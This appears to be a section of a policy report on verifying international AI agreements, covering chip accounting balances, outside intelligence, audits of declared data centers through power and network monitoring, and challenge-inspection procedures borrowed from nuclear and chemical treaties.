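Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looks for an AI equivalent of each of 24 IAEA tools. Krawec rates a shared database of public information as highly feasible because researchers could build one without any government's consent. A compulsory inventory of the hardware in each data center would be much more useful for finding missing chips, but Krawec rates its feasibility as low because no international body could demand it.

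Several proposals deal with *undeclared clusters*, groups of AI chips that are large enough to fall under an agreement but missing from the declaration. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists methods that need little or no cooperation from the suspected state, including satellite images, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence, and gives at least one way to evade each method. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes tracing random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction. It treats satellite images, suppliers' records and public information only as supplements, since a careful government could get around them.

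Inspectors could look for the chips or the buildings that house them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer to track the chips, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones, while a government can spread a training run over many small data centers. They calculate that a data center with 5,000 H100 chips would need about 6 megawatts, similar to 5,500 American homes. Seven unremarkable buildings of that size could hold the 32,000 chips estimated earlier for a large run. Linking distant buildings makes training less efficient, but a government determined to cheat could accept a 30 percent loss of efficiency. Tracking chips therefore seems the better main method, with searches for buildings as a check on it.

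### Six outside sources

| Source | Who controls it | What it reveals | How a government could distort it | What could expose the distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers' sales and shipping records | Chip designers, factories and distributors | How many chips went to each buyer | Buy through front companies or relabel the goods | Serial numbers at the buyer's site, and customs records abroad |
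| Equipment suppliers' records | Makers of memory, chip-making machines, transformers and cooling | How many chips a factory could make, or a site could run | Stockpile parts or order through an ordinary cloud company | Satellite images of the site, and chip sales that don't match the parts |
| Electricity and cooling data | Utilities, often state-owned | Roughly how much computing a site could do | Falsify meter data or generate power on site | Infrared images, fuel deliveries and transformer orders |
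| Satellite and infrared images | Commercial operators and foreign governments | Construction, cooling equipment and waste heat | Build underground or release the heat into water | Excavation contracts, power supply and equipment orders |
| Public records | Local offices, companies, courts and the press | Land purchases, permits, hiring and company finances | Classify or censor records, or plant false ones | Archived copies, foreign company filings and images |
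| National technical means | Rival governments | Potentially almost anything, including intercepted messages | Stage decoys or feed false information to spies | Commercial images, and chip or equipment records |

Sales records can be accurate and still mislead inspectors. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI chip and found a component made by TSMC, although American rules barred TSMC from making such chips for Huawei. TSMC had sold matching components to another Chinese company, Sophgo, which denied any business with Huawei. In 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported that officials estimated Huawei had obtained more than two million of these components through front companies. Inspectors reading TSMC's sales ledger would have seen a genuine order from Sophgo, and it took a physical examination of the chip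 to discover that Huawei was using the component.

Inspectors could check chip makers' reports against their suppliers' records. Each H100 chip uses five stacks of a specialised memory that has come mostly from two South Korean companies and one American company. A factory that received 500,000 stacks could have made up to 100,000 H100s, so inspectors would need an explanation if it reported only 60,000. They could also check the records of ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. These checks become weaker as China develops its own memory and machines, because its government can instruct the companies that would hold the records.

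Inspectors can roughly estimate a site's computing from its energy use, as Wasil and colleagues suggest, but the estimate would probably reveal only large violations. Most data centers use their power for ordinary computing, so a high reading doesn't prove that a building contains AI chips. A government could also put the chips inside a power station, where their consumption would not appear on the public grid. Scher and Thiergart point out that a single American naval reactor can generate tens of megawatts or more.

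Satellite images work well for checking data centers that nobody is trying to hide. In November 2025 the research group Epoch AI published a survey of large American data centers that used building permits and images of cooling equipment to estimate their electrical power. The first release covered about 15 percent of the world's AI computing power. The sites were all large commercial projects, and many of the owners had advertised them. Infrared images might reveal a concealed site by its heat, but not if the operator pumps the heat into a lake or river.

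Inspectors could search public records much as the IAEA already does. According to Krawec, the agency's software collects news, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day and ranks them by relevance, and analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day correcting the results. A similar system for monitoring AI programs could add patents, job advertisements and shipping notices. It would work better in countries with a free press. China has restricted foreign access to some company and academic databases since 2023, so a gap in the records there could be due to secrecy or censorship, or have no significance.

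National technical means are a state's own satellites and other intelligence systems. They can detect things that no company will disclose, but few countries have good ones. Baker and colleagues suggest that in a treaty between the United States and China, smaller members could rely on each power to watch the other. This would protect them somewhat if one power cheated, but not if the two agreed to overlook each other's violations.

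Inspectors get the most from these sources by combining them, because a government that hides a site from one often has to expose it to another. A data center on the seabed would be invisible to most satellites, but the government might have to hire one of the few companies that know how to build it. The sources have to be independent, though, because a state that owns the electricity grid and runs the customs office could instruct both to report false figures that match.

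### A chip balance

The most direct test of completeness is to add up all the chips a country should have and subtract those that inspectors can account for. Nuclear accountants do this with uranium and plutonium. The Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted For* gives a formula that adds what arrived to the opening stock, subtracts what left, and compares the result with the stock present. In this example, the five million chips received include any that the country had when the agreement began.

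| Item | Chips |
|---|---|
| Received | 5,000,000 |
| At inspected sites | 4,400,000 |
| Exported | 200,000 |
| Retired | 150,000 |
| Declared as excluded | 150,000 |
| Missing | 100,000 |

A gap of 100,000 chips is enough for three large training runs at once. But if the figure of 5 million chips received could be wrong by 2 percent, the error could be as large as the gap. The country might have received only 4.9 million chips and be hiding none, or it might have received 5.1 million and be hiding 200,000.

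The accuracy inspectors need depends on how many missing chips they want to detect and how often they can tolerate being wrong. Suppose they want a 5 percent chance of raising a false alarm against an honest country and a 95 percent chance of catching a country that hides 32,000 chips. If errors are normally distributed, they must set the alarm threshold 1.65 standard deviations above zero missing chips to meet the first target. To meet the second, 32,000 missing chips must be another 1.65 standard deviations above the threshold. The 32,000 chips must therefore equal about 3.3 standard deviations, so the standard deviation can be at most about 9,700 chips, or 0.19 percent of receipts.

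That allowance has to cover errors in every line of the balance. If receipts alone had a standard error of 0.15 percent, or 7,500 chips, only about 6,000 would remain for independent errors in everything else. With a standard error of 2 percent, inspectors would set the alarm at about 165,000 chips and catch a country hiding 32,000 only about 9 percent of the time, slightly more often than they would falsely accuse an honest country.

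These targets depend on how much doubt a government chooses to accept. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Each government chose its number this way, not by scientific calculation. A government that accepted a 20 percent chance of missing 32,000 chips could tolerate somewhat larger errors, but they would still have to be far below 2 percent.

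Nuclear inspectors face this problem at plants that handle plutonium in bulk. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* cites a 1990 paper in which Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology concluded that the IAEA couldn't meet its own detection goals at the largest of these plants. If a plant processes 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a 1 percent error is 80 kg, ten times the amount the agency treats as enough for a bomb.

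Chips are easier to account for than plutonium because they can be counted one by one. The Department of Energy notes that the balance for countable items should be exactly zero, and that any gap points to a problem such as an accounting mistake. For an exact count, inspectors need a list of serial numbers from the chip makers, since a total estimated from revenue has the same kind of error as a measurement of plutonium. If 100,000 chips were unaccounted for, the list would let inspectors identify each one and trace it to its last known owner.

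Inspectors could then test the list with a fairly small sample. If a government has diverted 32,000 of five million chips, a random draw of about 470 serial numbers has a 95 percent chance of including at least one diverted chip. Inspectors would ask the government to account for every chip drawn. But if clerical errors affected half a percent of the records, the same draw would also include two or three of those errors, and inspectors would have to trace each one.

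The government could still give false answers. In the example, it reports 150,000 chips as retired and places another 150,000 in the security exclusion. If it kept 32,000 chips that it had reported scrapping, no gap would appear. Inspectors should watch the destruction or receive the chips' remains. The government should also deposit a sealed list of excluded serial numbers before each draw, so that it can't add a missing chip to the exclusion afterwards. Exports are easier to verify because the receiving country can confirm them. A later section covers how to check the 4.4 million chips at declared sites.

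### What weakens the balance

A chip that never entered the records doesn't show up as missing. This makes smuggling, domestic production and old stock more dangerous than ordinary counting errors, because a government could have a large secret program while its chip accounts balance exactly.

Smuggling is already common. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Its middle estimate of 140,000 is more than four times the 32,000 needed for a run, though the wide range shows how little outsiders know. In December 2025 the US Justice Department described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, some with the labels of an apparently fictitious company. At $30,000 each, that would be about 5,000 chips.

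Those smugglers were evading American export rules, not an AI treaty, and China could still declare the chips. If it didn't, inspectors would be more likely to notice the loss in the countries along the smuggling route. A chip sold to a company in Malaysia and smuggled to China would be missing from Malaysia's balance. The inspectorate should therefore keep a world total, starting with what the factories made, and require a balance from every country that imports many chips.

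Outside estimates of domestic production are also too imprecise. In June 2025 a senior US export official told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading model in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output, which implies about 300,000 for 2025. The two figures for 2025 differ by more chips than a large run requires, even allowing for each chip being less powerful than an H100. Inspectors would need to count chips inside Chinese factories, or at least the memory and machines going into those factories.

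Chips acquired before the agreement are harder still to account for. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that companies had sold more than 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide. Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of where such chips were, although they thought that self-reporting and the small number of manufacturers could help to locate many of them. Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem when South Africa joined the safeguards system in 1991. They studied old operating records and interviewed staff, and within about a year they reported no evidence that the country's opening inventory was incomplete. This is a hopeful precedent, but South Africa had already given up its weapons and wanted inspectors to believe it. An AI treaty could give governments a period to declare old chips without penalty, which would help with honest owners but do little about those determined to hide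 their chips.

Algorithmic progress makes the balance less useful even if every count is perfect. The yearly fall of two thirds in computing needs, assumed earlier for illustration, matches the estimate that Scher and Thiergart use. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) gives a newer estimate of about five sixths. At that rate, a run that needed 32,000 chips would need about 5,300 after one year and 900 after two. To detect 900 missing chips among five million with the same reliability, inspectors would need a standard error below 270 chips, or 0.005 percent. No count based on sales estimates will ever be that precise, and a serial-number register would need exceptionally accurate records.

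The balance would still limit what a government could do in secret. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips might train a model equal to the best of two years earlier, while competitors with a million declared chips trained much better ones. The balance remains useful for longer if the treaty is meant to stop any state from gaining a large secret lead than if it is meant to keep a particular dangerous ability out of everyone's hands.

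### Intelligence from rival governments

Much of the evidence for an undeclared cluster would come from governments that want to embarrass the accused state or slow its AI program, and those governments could be wrong or lie. The IAEA has never had a clear mandate to use information from other states. Rosenthal and colleagues note that its board has neither endorsed nor rejected the practice, though it has become common. The IAEA acknowledges that some of the information it received turned out not to be credible.

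In a well-known failure in early 2003, the United States gave the IAEA documents that supposedly showed Iraq arranging to buy uranium from Niger. IAEA staff compared them with genuine correspondence and found that they were forgeries. One letter, dated 2000, was signed by a minister who had left office in 1989. The agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported this to the Security Council on 7 March, and the invasion of Iraq began 13 days later.

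The American images of North Korea ten years earlier had been much more useful, and inspectors could compare them with their own samples. An inspectorate that refused all intelligence would have avoided the forgeries but lost the images too. It could reasonably accept information from anyone under rules like these:

1. The supplier hands over the original image, document or recording where possible, and states how it got it. A summary is only a reason to look further.
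2. Inspectors look for support from a source that the supplier doesn't control and that doesn't go back to the same informant.
3. They test details that could prove the claim false, such as dates, coordinates, serial numbers and the names of officials.
4. They put the claim to the accused state before publishing it, withholding only what would expose an informant or help the state remove evidence.
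5. They keep a record of how often each supplier's past claims were right.
6. They give the supplier nothing in return beyond what all members receive.

The second rule matters because several reports from one source can look like independent confirmation. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a hidden site exists, then receives a report that is three times as likely if the site exists as if it doesn't. The chance rises to about 43 percent. A second, equally strong report from an independent source would raise it to about 69 percent. If the second report comes from the same informant, the chance should stay at 43 percent, even if a different government sends it.

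The last rule protects the accused state. In 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi security forces, which damaged the inspectors' standing with governments that had supported them. Daley warns that a rival could similarly combine harmless-looking records of chip use with images and hiring data to work out an AI laboratory's schedule. A government that expects this will disclose less, and inspectors will then depend even more on its rivals' intelligence.

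These rules would slow inspectors down, and a government could use the delay to move its chips. The standard of proof should therefore depend on what the inspectors want to do. An uncorroborated tip can justify buying a satellite image the same day. A request to visit should require a specific location and some independent evidence. Before inspectors report an undeclared cluster to the treaty's members, they should have evidence they collected themselves, such as a chip whose serial number is missing from the register, or the testimony of someone who worked at the site.

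## Checking declared sites without relying on the authority's measurements

The chip balance in the previous section counted 4.4 million chips at inspected sites. The national authority would first produce that figure by adding up the numbers on forms filed by data center operators, and inspectors need a way to confirm it. Nuclear inspectors have faced this problem since 1971, when the IAEA adopted its model agreement for states without nuclear weapons. Under that agreement, inspectors work from data from the state's own accounting system. But as Rosenthal and colleagues explain, the agency must verify the system's findings with independent measurements and may not simply accept the state's assertion that nothing is missing.

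### How inspectors audit a state's books

Inspectors begin an audit by comparing a plant's operating records with its accounts, and both with the reports the state has sent to the IAEA. If the plant shipped 40 drums in March, its store should hold 40 fewer and the receiving plant should have logged 40 arriving. Inspectors then count the items in the store, check labels and seals, and remeasure a random selection with their own instruments.

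The IAEA plans for falsifications of different sizes. A state might replace a drum of uranium with a dummy, remove half its contents, or take a little from every drum. A quick radiation reading exposes the dummy, but finding small removals takes precise weighing and laboratory analysis.

Inspectors also look for errors that run mostly in one direction. Suppose a store holds 1,000 canisters, each declared to contain 2 kg of plutonium, and the inspectors' instrument has a random error of 20 grams per reading. If the state has taken 10 grams from each canister, no single reading looks wrong. But random errors fall on both sides of the true figure and mostly cancel out, so the average of 40 readings has a standard error of only about 3 grams. An average shortfall of 10 grams would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Across the whole store, it would amount to 10 kg of missing plutonium, more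 than enough for a bomb. Inspectors must first test the instrument on a known sample, because one that always reads low would produce the same pattern.

A data center operator could cheat the same way with computing time. If the operator logged every job as taking 3 percent longer than it did, no single log would stand out, but a site with 100,000 chips would have the equivalent of about 3,000 free for secret work.

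### The same steps in a data center

| Nuclear inspection | Data center counterpart | What it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Compare plant records with the state's reports | Compare purchase, repair and job records with the declaration | Careless falsification |
| Count drums and fuel rods | Count racks and chips, including spares | Missing or extra chips |
| Check labels | Read serial numbers | Substituted chips |
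| Compare the plant with its design | Measure rooms and trace cables and pipes against the building plans | Hidden rooms |
| Seal containers and film storage areas | Seal racks and film the doors | Changes between visits |
| Remeasure the material | Measure power and network traffic, and re-run some jobs | False accounts of what the chips computed |

Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could immediately start visiting data centers, counting chips and installing cameras if governments let them in. Everything in the table except the last row uses ordinary tools.

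Reading serial numbers takes more care than counting. If inspectors read them from the operator's software, the operator can make it display any number. Some chips, including Nvidia's H100, contain a secret cryptographic key, so inspectors could send a chip a random message and check its signed reply. But Harack and colleagues warn of serious doubts about how secure such keys are, and anyone who had copied a key could send the reply from another building. They also mention a much simpler method, putting glittery adhesive on the hardware and photographing it. The pattern of flakes is very hard to reproduce, so a different pattern at the next visit means somebody has swapped or opened the part.

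To find a hidden room, inspectors can compare the power entering the building with the power the listed equipment needs. If a site receives 40 megawatts and its listed racks and cooling account for 30, the other 10 could run about 7,000 H100 chips. The gap may have an innocent explanation, such as a hall whose racks haven't been installed yet, but inspectors can check by following the cables.

Repairs would probably cause the most trouble in practice, because a technician who opens a sealed rack to replace a chip could also add a radio or a second network card. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) estimates from Meta's records of a large training run that a cluster of 200,000 AI chips would have about 96 unexpected failures a day. Inspectors would need a permanent team on site to watch each repair. Operators could instead leave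 dead chips in place and replace them in weekly batches with an inspector present, though some racks would sit idle in the meantime.

### Choosing 57 racks out of 1,000

Inspectors can't open every rack, but they can learn a lot from a random sample. Suppose a site has 1,000 racks and the authority has falsely described 50 of them. The chance that the first rack drawn is honest is 950 in 1,000. If it is, the chance for the second is 949 in 999, and so on. After 57 draws, the chance of having missed all the false racks is

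(950/1,000) × (949/999) × … × (894/944) ≈ 0.049

so inspectors have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. The IAEA chose a similar target, 90 to 95 percent, for its most sensitive material.

This result depends on several assumptions:

- **The number of false racks is at least 50.** If the authority falsified only five, 57 draws would find one about a quarter of the time, and inspectors would need about 450 draws to reach 95 percent.
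- **Opening a false rack always exposes it.** If inspectors recognised only half the false racks they opened, they would need about 115 draws.
- **Nobody can alter the racks after the draw.** The operator must commit to a description of every rack beforehand, and nobody may move equipment until the inspectors finish.
- **The draw is random, and the host can't predict it.**

The host might also worry that inspectors will pretend to choose at random while picking the racks they most want to see. A coin-flip protocol can reassure both sides. Each side writes down a secret number and gives the other a sealed copy. They then open both copies and combine the numbers to select the racks. As long as one side picked its number at random, the other can't steer the result. Cankaya and colleagues propose a digital version of this protocol for a different purpose, described below.

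Inspectors can also use sampling to check computer records, which are too numerous to read in full. If they draw *k* records at random from a very large set in which a share *p* is false, their chance of catching at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1 percent of records are false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of catching one, however many records the site produces.

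These checks don't cover sites missing from the list. If the government has another 1,000 racks in an undeclared building, inspectors have no chance of drawing one of them in their sample. Only the outside evidence and the chip balance in the previous section can help detect them.

### An instrument that both sides can trust

Inspectors who rely on the operator's power meters are still trusting the authority's measurements. If they bring their own meters, the host may reasonably fear that these also collect secrets. Harack and colleagues note that someone who samples a chip's power use 1,000 times a second can extract some of the data it is processing. Inspectors also have to assume that the host will try to make any instrument on its territory give false readings.

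Researchers on nuclear disarmament have worked on the same problem for decades, because a detector that can confirm a warhead is real might also reveal its design. Their methods could also work for a power meter. The two sides would jointly buy 20 identical meters, and a coin-flip protocol would assign five to each side to take apart and the other ten to the data center. If the host had tampered with six of the 20, there would be about an 87 percent chance that the inspectors' five included at least one of them. The two sides would then install the ten in sealed enclosures that show any attempt to open them. After a year, they would also take apart some of the used meters. They would do this in a shared laboratory because a used meter may contain the host's secrets.

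Random selection works best when a cheater would need to alter many units. Harack and colleagues point out that checking a sample gives little protection if one altered device is enough. There is also no known way to inspect an advanced chip completely without destroying it, or to prove that two such chips are identical. Inspectors can reliably examine much simpler, older chips, so the two sides should build their instruments from those wherever possible.

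Each side could also use its own instrument instead of sharing one. An optical splitter, a passive piece of glass that divides the light in a fibre cable between two outputs, lets each side attach its own device to the same signal so that the two can compare results. A disagreement would show that something was wrong but not which side caused it. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on the forum LessWrong, therefore recommends that the two sides agree in advance on steps for investigating a mismatch, ending in a finding of either technical error or malice. It also recommends testing the system beforehand to learn what false alarms it usually produces.

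### What power and network readings reveal

The early dispute over nuclear safeguards was partly about whether inspectors should look for undeclared activity inside declared plants, such as an enrichment plant secretly making weapons-grade uranium. States accepted these checks well before they accepted a search of the whole country. The AI equivalent is a data center declared as answering customers' questions that also trains a secret model.

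*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports the best public test of whether power readings could reveal hidden training. Kimpson clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A program learned the current patterns of permitted activity (answering prompts and idling) and flagged anything else. Kimpson then hid training in five ways, for example by alternating it with permitted work. The program flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second stretches that contained training. In a continuous test, it also caught all 188 training episodes, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

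This is an impressive result for such a cheap sensor, but the method depends on a recording of only permitted work, which inspectors have to make on the operator's own chip. Kimpson found that slipping about 90 seconds of training into the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm threshold was enough to hide one form of disguised training from the monitor. The monitor still raised no alarms on permitted work and still flagged undisguised training, so a simple test wouldn't have exposed the problem. Kimpson compares this to warhead inspection, where the hard part is proving that the reference warhead is genuine.

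The test was also small, using one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than a frontier model. The operator didn't adapt its disguises to the detector. Kimpson reports that two other studies from 2026 trained programs to recognise training directly, with 97 and 98 percent accuracy. But detection fell as low as 43 percent against a disguise the programs had not seen, and Kimpson's own test did not include that disguise.

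Network traffic is a second source of evidence. Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway on every cable that connects a cluster to the outside world. The gateway computes a *hash* of the data passing through, a short string that anyone can recalculate from the data but that doesn't reveal it. Inspectors receive only the hashes, but they can later pick some at random and demand the original data. If the operator has altered even one character, the hash won't match. The gateway also uses random numbers from the coin-flip protocol to overwrite parts of each message where an operator could hide a signal.

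The gateway is meant to stop an operator from getting the results of secret work out of the building, not from doing the work. Some data could still leak, because AI models' answers vary slightly for technical reasons and an operator could hide data in that variation. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that in the worst case an operator could smuggle a one-terabyte model out of a 200,000-chip cluster in under three days. Operators could prevent most of this leakage by making their models' answers exactly reproducible, which some software already does.

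Inspectors could also limit what the chips can do. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data center into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow links can carry text to customers but not the much larger flow of data that groups would have to exchange to train a large model together. Inspectors would need physical access and continued monitoring, but wouldn't have to see any code. This seems the most practical of the proposals for sites that only serve customers, though it would be useless at a site where the agreement allows training.

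### The Oxford scheme

Harack and colleagues, in the Oxford report introduced earlier, try to solve the remaining problem, which is checking the computation itself without exposing it. Their scheme has two main parts. One is simple verification hardware in the host's data center, and the other is a second, *mutually verified* data center in a neutral place, which both sides inspect and monitor. A check would go roughly as follows:

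1. Both sides inspect the equipment in the two buildings and then monitor it for tampering.
2. While the host's chips work, network hardware produces hashes of the data that moves between them and sends the hashes to the inspectors. Security features already built into some AI chips could do this instead.
3. The host sends the underlying data, encrypted, to the neutral data center, where computers confirm that it matches the hashes.
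4. The inspectors' test programs run on that data. They might check that a training run stayed below a size limit, or repeat part of it to see whether the result is the same.
5. Both sides learn only the result, and the computers delete the data.

The host can read the test programs before they run, though inspectors may keep some test questions secret so that nobody can prepare for them. If the automatic tests can't settle a dispute, human assessors could examine the data and report only yes or no. Because assessors would remember what they saw, Harack and colleagues consider banning them from AI jobs afterwards, or in extreme cases keeping them in isolated facilities for years. They admit that isolation looks unworkable in most situations.

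The scheme can check only rules that a computer can test. It works poorly for AI systems that use the internet while they run, because data then enters and leaves in ways that are hard to verify. The two governments must also agree on a location for the neutral data center, knowing that the host country could seize it.

Harack and colleagues wrote in 2025 that rules for data centers could become verifiable within a few years of serious effort. By late 2026, researchers had tested some of the parts separately:

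| Part | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Counting, seals and cameras | Ready to use where governments grant access |
| Power monitoring | Tested on single chips |
| Security features in AI chips | On sale, but Nvidia did not design the version in its H100 generation to withstand sophisticated physical attacks |
| Network hardware that produces hashes | Designed and partly simulated in software, with no full demonstration |
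| Exact re-running of AI jobs | Possible on the same hardware with the same settings |
| Neutral data center | None publicly known |

The network hardware needs more development. The simulation by Cankaya and colleagues handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical data center link carries 100,000. Other engineers, however, have built similar devices that run at full speed. For taps on the much faster connections between chips, Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists basic open questions, including whether the light will need amplifying after a splitter divides it. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* combines taps, random checks and an isolated facility in a design that has not yet been built. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a planned site where attackers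 would try to defeat different combinations of these tools.

Cryptographic proofs could in principle replace the neutral data center. The host would publish a proof that a computation followed the rules, and anyone could check the proof without seeing the data. But producing such proofs takes enormous amounts of computing, and *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) lists seven problems that engineers must solve before the method becomes practical. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that, across the field, the tools a treaty would need most are still in research.

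### True chips, false workloads

An authority could therefore pass every physical check and still mislead inspectors, for example by reporting that its chips were training a medical model when they were training one to attack computer networks. Power monitoring probably wouldn't expose this, because two training runs of the same size may draw almost the same current even if one uses medical records and the other malicious code. Kimpson's detector could treat all training as suspicious because the declared work included none, but here the declared work is itself training.

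The most promising method is to re-run some of the declared work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have operators declare their workloads and inspectors repeat some of them. Inspectors could also add up the computing time that the verified jobs needed and compare it with what the chips could have supplied. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can't account for 10 percent of that time, the operator could have used 720,000 chip-hours for something else. A training run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours on H100s, so the site would need about eight years to finish one at that rate. But a government that diverted 10 percent from each of 20 such sites could finish in about five months, if it could link the sites efficiently. Inspectors should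 therefore limit unexplained computing across the whole country rather than at each site separately.

A government could still submit false work for inspectors to re-run. It might write code that does something innocent when they repeat a short stretch and something else over the full run. Baker and colleagues list detecting such code as an unsolved problem, and expect that governments could get around the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress. Even a perfect repetition would not show how the government will use the model, because it shows only what the chips calculated.

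Inspectors could start collecting hashes under an agreement before anyone has built a neutral data center. Operators would keep the original data, at some expense, so that inspectors could test it once the center existed. The authority would have to commit to its account of each training run during the run, without knowing which parts inspectors would later ask to see. The hashes would have to come from hardware the inspectors trusted, because an operator who controlled the hardware could hash an invented record from the start.

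## Getting answers about sites the government calls military

The checks in the previous section work only if inspectors can enter the building. If the government says the building is military, inspectors first have to get the government to let them in, or at least to answer a question about what is inside. The chemical and nuclear treaties give them several ways to try.

### From a written question to a challenge inspection

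Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the mildest step is to request clarification, as other members did from Russia over the poisoning of Navalny. If a state still has doubts 60 days after asking the Executive Council for clarification, it can request a special session of all the members under the article on *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*. In *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (edited by Thakur and Haru, 2006), Robert Mathews reports that a number of members had settled concerns through clarification. But the answer is still the government's own account, and no inspector has seen the site.

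The IAEA can go further and request a *special inspection*, which can take inspectors to places that routine visits don't cover. The *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) quotes the rules from North Korea's agreement, under which the agency may ask for a special inspection when it considers the state's information and explanations inadequate. The two sides then consult, and inspectors need the state's consent to go anywhere new. If the state refuses, the IAEA's board can declare the access "essential and urgent" and call on the state to grant it without waiting for arbitration.

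A challenge inspection leaves the host less room to refuse, but the OPCW's inspectors can't start one. A member state has to name the site, describe its concern and submit the information behind it. The Chemical Weapons Convention's annex *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets the timetable.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before inspectors land | The OPCW tells the host which site they will inspect |
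| Within 12 hours after landing | The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| Within 24 hours | The host accepts the requested boundary or proposes another |
| Within 36 hours | The host brings inspectors to the boundary |
| Up to 72 hours after that | The two sides negotiate; if they fail, the host's boundary applies |
| Within 108 hours after landing | The host lets inspectors inside |
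| The next 84 hours | Inspectors work on the site, unless the host agrees to more time |

The host can therefore have five days between learning the location and letting inspectors in. That is far too long at a data center, where staff can delete a job in an afternoon.

Inspectors can enter declared sites much sooner. The host must bring them to a declared chemical plant within 24 hours of their landing and may then brief them for at most three hours. This is a good reason to keep military data centers in an AI declaration, even if their contents stay secret, because under the same limits inspectors could get inside in about 27 hours instead of 108.

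The host can propose a larger area than the one requested, but not a smaller one, since its boundary must include the whole requested area. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, reports that 28 experts at a workshop thought a host might enlarge the area to keep inspectors away from a sensitive building or to gain more places to hide things. Inspectors may check trucks leaving the site, but not staff or their private cars. According to Tucker, the OPCW had no faith in the vehicle records the host makes before inspectors reach the gates.

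Inside, the host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and let inspectors choose only a certain number of buildings to enter. It must also make every reasonable effort to show that anything it has covered is unrelated to the suspected violation, for instance by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look in from the doorway. It may use these measures to protect national security, but not to conceal a violation. Afterwards, the inspectors report what they found and how much access they got.

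The Executive Council can stop a challenge inspection if, within 12 hours of receiving the request, three quarters of all its members (31 of 41) vote that it is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. The accusing and accused states can't vote, and an absent member in effect supports the inspection. Few governments have enough allies to win such a vote. When the OPCW's whole membership voted to suspend Syria's rights in 2021, only 15 states voted against.

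### Why nobody has requested one

In 1992 some people expected at least three or four challenge inspections a year, Mathews recalls. There have been none.

Asada suggests that accusers fear inspectors will find nothing, because the public might then conclude that the suspect was innocent, and the accuser would find it harder to justify acting alone. The public would often be wrong. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a site hides a weapons program, and that inspectors would find proof 40 percent of the time if it did. If they find nothing, the chance falls only to about 47 percent. But newspapers would probably report that the inspectors had cleared the site.

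This fear may have mattered in April 2018, when the United States, Britain and France fired missiles at three Syrian sites, including a research center at Barzah. Greengarden argues in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that they should have requested an inspection instead, since they knew exactly which buildings they suspected. However, the OPCW had already inspected Barzah twice in 2017 and seen nothing that broke the convention, although Syria had more than five weeks to prepare for the first visit. A third clean report would have made the strikes harder to defend.

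Fear of a retaliatory request partly explains American caution, given the president's power to refuse inspections. It is a much weaker explanation for Britain, which also never requested an inspection, even though it held trial inspections at its own government sites and urged other members to use the procedure regularly.

A powerful patron could also discourage an accuser. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2026 study from Uppsala University, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari think that challenge inspections go unused when the violator has a great power behind it, but they give no figures. This explanation fits Syria, which had Russia's protection, although Russia could not have found the 31 votes needed to stop an inspection. It fits Iran and Sudan less well. The United States accused Iran in 2003 and also voiced concern about Sudan, but it requested no challenge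 inspection in either country, even though neither had a protector as committed as Russia later was to Assad.

In other cases, governments had other procedures available. *The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bertha, 2021) describes how the UN and the OPCW set up special bodies to investigate chemical attacks in Syria, where the Security Council had already ordered the government to admit inspectors anywhere. Ukraine, which has strong reason to accuse Russia, has also chosen other procedures. It backed the European governments' request for clarification over Navalny's death (Ukraine, 2026) and asked the OPCW for an "independent and impartial mechanism" to investigate battlefield attacks (Arise News, *Ukraine Calls for Probe into Suspected Russian Use of Chemical Weapons*).

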